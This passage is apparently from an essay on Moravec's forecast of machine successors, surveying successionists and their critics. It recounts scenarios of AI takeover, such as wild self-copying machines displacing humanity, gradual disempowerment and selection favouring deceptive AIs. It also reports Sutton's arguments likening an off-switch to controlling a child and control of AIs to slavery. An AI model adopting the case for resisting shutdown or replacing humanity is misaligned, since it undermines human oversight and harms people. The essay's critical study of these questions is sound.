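Robots also need repair. In 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours. The forearm failed most often, and Figure's engineers redesigned it. A robot population that met Moravec's condition would have to notice such a weakness, then design, make and install the new forearm.

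Programs are very easy to reproduce. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in less than half an hour. No organism passes on so much information so quickly. But the copy can't do anything without a computer to run it.

Making the hardware still takes a large part of the human economy. Factories used about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024 and installed 542,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots near Mount Fuji, on production lines that can run for up to 30 days with nobody on the floor. People still design those robots, supply the parts and service the lines.

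Chips are harder still. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan, which employs more than 80,000 people, makes most of the advanced chips. Both companies depend on mines, chemical works, glassmakers and shipping lines. Even if robots did 99% of this work, they would not meet Moravec's condition, because production would stop without the remaining 1%, though a stock of spare parts would delay this.

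Machines have come much closer to self-improvement. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had sped up a key calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it had slightly improved the process that produced it. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was already writing 90% of his company's code.

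AI's part in research has grown since then, but the share of code it writes doesn't measure its share of research, because researchers also decide which questions matter, judge ambiguous results and allocate scarce computing time. Even if research were completely automated, AI would still depend on people for its chips. But that automation might shorten the time until robots could make them, so self-improvement could matter more to Moravec's schedule than its present results suggest.

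None of this contradicts Moravec's schedule, but it shows that his forecast now depends more on whether machines can run mines, factories and power grids than on whether they can think.

### Clay could not see it coming

The largest difference between the two takeovers is that people can read a forecast of their replacement decades in advance and change what they build. In *Life's Crystal Code*, Cairns-Smith said of the ancient takeover, "Of course there was no foresight here." Even if clay crystals would have benefited from making less RNA, only selection could have brought about that change.

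Foresight can also speed up a takeover. Clay could not have evolved through changes that were harmful at first, but investors will pay for years of unprofitable work on robots because they expect a return later. Some engineers also want machine successors as an end in itself.

People need more than foresight to refuse a genetic takeover. If communities with more machines grow faster, as Moravec argued in the 1970s, a community that held back would become a smaller part of the whole. Foresight protects people in that situation only if they can agree on limits and keep to them even when breaking them would give them an advantage. The clay crystals that genes may have replaced could not make such agreements.

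## Whether machine successors should be welcomed

Even if people could agree to stop a genetic takeover, they would still have to decide whether they wanted to. Moravec thought they should let it happen and be glad of it.

### Moravec's case

A decade after the workshop, Moravec made his plainest case for welcoming machine successors in *Robot*, the 1998 book that updated *Mind Children*. He described intelligent machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and as humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He concluded that people should give these mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

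Parents expect their children to outlive them and one day run the world without them, and nobody calls this extinction. Moravec told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, that robots would mean human extinction no more than a new generation of children does. Shared genes don't seem essential, since adoptive parents also leave the world to their children, along with their language, skills and values. If culture is already the larger part of human heredity, as Moravec believed, then a machine that has learned everything it knows from people inherits most of what they have to pass on.

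Moravec also thought that staying human was a poor long-term choice, because an ice age, an incurable disease, a comet or a change in the sun would eventually overwhelm people in their present form, while machines could live where people can't. He told Platt that returning to a simpler life wouldn't solve the problem, because most people would starve. He also saw little value in "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

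Moravec expected people to have a comfortable retirement before giving way to machines. By about 2040, robots would do every job better than people, and companies would run without human workers or managers. Governments would tax these companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. People could then return to something like the village life that he thought suited their instincts. The plan depended on "tame" machines, programmed to obey the law and pay their taxes. Antitrust rules would break up companies that grew too large, and law-abiding companies would help to suppress any that went rogue. Platt objected that robot companies would look for loopholes, as human ones do, and that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to repair failures of the first. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable, and said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing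 humanity ever did.

Moravec didn't expect the retirement to last. Companies would move some of their work into space, where materials are plentiful and there are no safety rules. If a company failed and left its research robots unsupervised, they would keep copying themselves and competing for matter and sunlight. In *Robot*, he wrote that the future belongs to these "wild" intelligences. He expected them to spread back to Earth eventually, and told Platt that humanity would not survive this for long, although the takeover would be "swift and painless". As a consolation, he thought the machines would be curious about their origins and might recreate past people in simulations.

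This ending doesn't fit the comparison with parents. Parents die of old age however their children turn out, but the people in Moravec's story could have kept having human children for a very long time if machines had not taken over their planet. The comparison fits the retirement better, in which people give up their work and power but keep their lives.

### The first reactions

The early reviews discuss *Mind Children* rather than the later chapter, and some readers missed the book's takeover argument. Kirkus Reviews (1988), for example, assured its readers that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec favoured symbiosis, with robot proxies for distant travel and copies of human minds as a kind of immortality.

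Leithauser took the title of his review from Moravec's remark that he had "no loyalty to DNA". He called the book a tonic but thought Moravec too cheerful about the moral and psychological harms. He noticed that Moravec introduced "pleasure" and "pain" as names for two kinds of signal in a robot's software, then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots felt them. Leithauser also suspected that mortality shapes people so deeply that an immortal human would no longer be human. He wrote that most art reaches across centuries because its makers and its audience are equally helpless in the face of death.

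Others were much more hostile. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired MIT computer scientist, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose used the word "horrific" twice in a long essay for *The New York Review of Books*. He theorized that no computation can produce consciousness, so in his view a person whose mind was transferred to a computer would die. A reviewer in the magazine Mediamatic treated the book as religion in disguise, a story in which life starts with clay and comes full circle with silicon. The reviewer also asked who would pay for autonomous robots, given that the Romans had steam engines and used them only in parades.

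Researchers in artificial life were friendlier, but Langton remarked that they had discussed ethics very little. jsr reprints his reply to a reporter who asked how he would feel about his children living among artificial life. Langton asked whether the reporter meant his biological children or "the artifactual children of my mind", a phrase he credited to Moravec. He said that both would be his children, in a sense.

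The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin gave the ethics much more space. In *Artificial Life* (1990), written for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday, they predicted that living things designed by humans would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They cited *Mind Children* on computing power but made their own moral argument. They wrote that no species has lasted forever and that humans may be the first to create their own successor. They argued that shunning artificial life without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism".

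Unlike Moravec, Farmer and Belin didn't assume that the successors would turn out well. They thought that artificial organisms would take on the character of whatever forces created them, and their worst case was an arms race. Once an army had self-reproducing war machines, people who changed their minds might be unable to dismantle them, and the machines' descendants might be more destructive than people. Peaceful uses might instead lead to beings wiser than humans. Even then, Farmer and Belin expected people to feel like the parents in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, whose children develop telepathy and become strangers to them. They called artificial life inevitable and said that people must steer it, starting with treaties against its military use.

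### Today's successionists and their critics

Writers now use the term AI succession for the replacement of humanity by AI as the leading form of intelligence, and call people who favour it successionists. The most eminent is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received computing's Turing Award in 2025. His slides for a talk about a decade earlier, *Creating Human-level AI*, reproduce Moravec's 1998 graph of growing computer power. In them, Sutton also divided the history of life into an age of replicators and a coming age of design, and advised his audience to "lose your sense of entitlement".

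Others hold views similar to Moravec's without necessarily citing him. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled that Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella holds that AI's purpose should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. He means an intelligence so capable and so valuable in itself that people would gladly let it decide the future of life.

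Successionists are few but well placed. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that people with such views hold positions of great influence (quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism to oppose them. At a successionist gathering, Vox's reporter met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that shape US policy, though attendance doesn't prove agreement. Among the critics, Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, lists Moravec with Ray Kurzweil as a source of the dream that technology will free the mind from the body.

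In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) tried to explain the view's appeal. He quoted Moravec's passage on mind children as an example of the material from which people assemble the ideology. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable relieves this tension, so Kulveit expected cultural evolution, the process at the centre of Moravec's argument, to favour the belief whether or not it was true.

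The researcher Richard Ngo replied that it was bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Another reader doubted that a wish to relieve tension explains most people's views, since many reach them by reasoning about value and consciousness. Kulveit replied to this reader that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he described, and that he doubted good arguments explain much of its spread. Ngo still seems right that the arguments themselves need answers, since people can believe something true because it comforts them.

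### Whether a machine can be an heir

Moravec expected robots to learn everything from people and to have goals that imitated human ones, so he thought even their remote descendants would keep many human priorities. Sutton relies less on this resemblance to humans. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He has also asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and told the *Journal* that there is nothing sacred about human DNA.

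In its strongest form, this view is that people matter for what they think, feel and create, not for what they are made of. If a machine had a richer inner life than any human, preferring a human because of their chemistry would look like prejudice.

Patel replied that kinship does not guarantee good values. The Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He compared making AI to raising children, since parents try to make their children honest and unwilling to do harm but don't plan their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and observed that children always develop values that seem strange to their grandparents. But grandchildren with strange values still need food, air and company, and they still die. This limits how far values can drift between human generations, and machines may not share these needs or die.

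Moravec's own forecast makes it hard to believe that human values would last. He described wild machines competing in space until their bodies shrank to almost nothing and nearly all their matter went into thinking. Competition that strong would presumably change their goals too, and kindness towards distant ancestors would survive only if it barely put them at a disadvantage. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety used similar evolutionary reasoning to reach the opposite judgement. He argued that companies and armies will keep and copy whichever AI systems help them compete, and that those may be the ones that deceive people and gather power.

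Sutton's research programme raises another difficulty. Moravec counted machines as children because they carry human culture, but Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, predicted that future systems will learn mainly from their own experience, which he expects to be much more powerful than learning from human data. He praised AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games. A system that worked everything out for itself would get little from people beyond its existence and perhaps its learning method, so its arrival might end human heredity without continuing it in a new form.

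Whether machine successors would have experiences is a harder question. Moravec largely avoided it, asking how anyone could prove that a robot which seemed conscious, and claimed to be, was not. That may be a good reason to treat such a robot kindly, but it's a weak reason to let robots replace everyone, because if they weren't conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy what they inherited.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander listed what would make him more willing to accept machine successors. He wanted them to be conscious, and noted that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, which present AIs lack. He also wanted many distinct individuals, and feared that millions of copies of one model might work more like a hive mind than a nation. He thought almost any goal would give a machine a reason to study physics, but not necessarily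 to make music. Faggella also counts consciousness among the traits of a worthy successor. On this point, some successionists and their critics disagree mainly about whether anyone could tell if a machine was conscious.

Another objection would apply even if the machines were conscious and good. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery conceded that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers, and would not let anyone replace her relatives with smarter and kinder people. One commenter replied that evolution also gave him a wish to hurt his opponents, which he works hard to suppress. Another thought this was a bad comparison, because people can love their own kind without giving up their other aims. The first commenter disagreed, saying that a world with no room for conscious machines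 would lose some happiness and variety. That is a reason to make room for machines, which is compatible with keeping people.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Moravec sometimes described the takeover as beyond anyone's control. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Yet in the same interview he gave his forecast at least a 50 per cent chance of coming true. His main reason for expecting the takeover was competition, since a company that automates a little more than its rivals will grow at their expense. He liked to recall "automate, emigrate, or evaporate", a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were ahead.

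Sutton gave Patel a more explicit argument that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, and that there is no consensus about how to run the world. He also said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

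The second and third steps now look the safest. The first describes the present, but the conclusion depends on it staying true. The argument could fail if governments agreed on just a few limits on the most powerful systems. The last step describes a tendency with exceptions. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not end up controlling it, although the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a politician is tiny compared with the one Sutton has in mind. His conclusion is also broader than Moravec's because it includes augmented humans, who might keep their DNA. Genes could therefore remain in use even if every step holds.

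Critics of succession have described in more detail how people could lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argued that this could happen without any AI rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes, and changes in each one make the others harder to correct. For example, a state that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to please voters, who then have less power to regulate those companies.

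This process closely resembles the retirement Moravec imagined for humans, until it goes wrong. His pensioners would depend on taxes from companies that no longer needed them, under laws that the companies would have a strong incentive to weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the outcome as a danger to resist, and its proposals include tracking how much influence people still have and limiting the influence of AI. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had gone further in 2000 when, partly in response to *Robot*, he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies altogether.

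Belief that machine succession is inevitable can also help to make it so, because people who think resistance is useless won't organise any. Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable wouldn't show that people should celebrate it. Death, for example, is probably inevitable for everyone now alive, but few people regard that as a reason for pride. Sutton goes from inevitability to celebration when he says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The pride needs a separate reason, which for Sutton is mostly the scientific achievement of understanding intelligence.

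### Whether people have to agree

When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want any of this, Moravec first answered that they would get used to it. His second, better reply was that nobody would force them. He thought people would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that could learn, then one that seemed to care about them.

However, a customer who buys a robot to clean the kitchen has not agreed to the end of humanity, though millions of such purchases lead to it. People who never buy a robot are displaced too. Moravec's last stage involves no purchase, since it begins with machines that a bankrupt company has abandoned in space.

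Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. But he also warned against thinking that "we are here first". He said that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, and that it is rather aggressive to insist that the whole future develop as one would like. When the *Journal* asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, as quoted by Slashdot, that it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back. That is difficult to reconcile with his view that change should be voluntary, unless the people concerned had agreed to it.

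The best argument on Sutton's side is that if some future AIs are persons, keeping them under permanent control is a kind of slavery. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggests treating certain AIs as citizens rather than tools, though not self-driving cars. In his older slides, he also warns that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent enemies. The slavery argument would give conscious AIs a strong claim to decent treatment once they exist, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create them or give them a right to everyone else's share of the world.

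The critics regard consent as decisive. Kulveit wrote that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could mostly get their way only by force or trickery. Stuart Russell (2024), in *AI*, mentioned colleagues who would get rid of humans altogether. He told his audience that he disagreed and that "we could take a vote on that", presumably expecting to win. Lanier has heard AI researchers dismiss the majority view by saying that having children makes people too attached to their species, an argument that would discount the opinions of the people with most at stake.

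A vote wouldn't protect everyone, though. One commenter on Panickssery's essay imagined a future majority that saw having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse. Such a majority could deny the remaining humans the descendants they wanted, even if the succession were slow and democratic.

Panickssery would accept change if it were gradual enough for each generation to come from the last and to endorse the next. People might eventually become very different in this way, and perhaps no longer biological. She contrasts such gradual change with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. Kulveit also allows that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over to machines, but he thinks people now are in no position to decide for everyone who could come after them.

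Moravec's strongest reason for wanting successors is compatible with waiting for that choice. Ice ages develop over thousands of years, and comets large enough to threaten humanity are rare. These dangers are reasons to have some means of survival eventually, but a mistaken handover this century might be impossible to undo.
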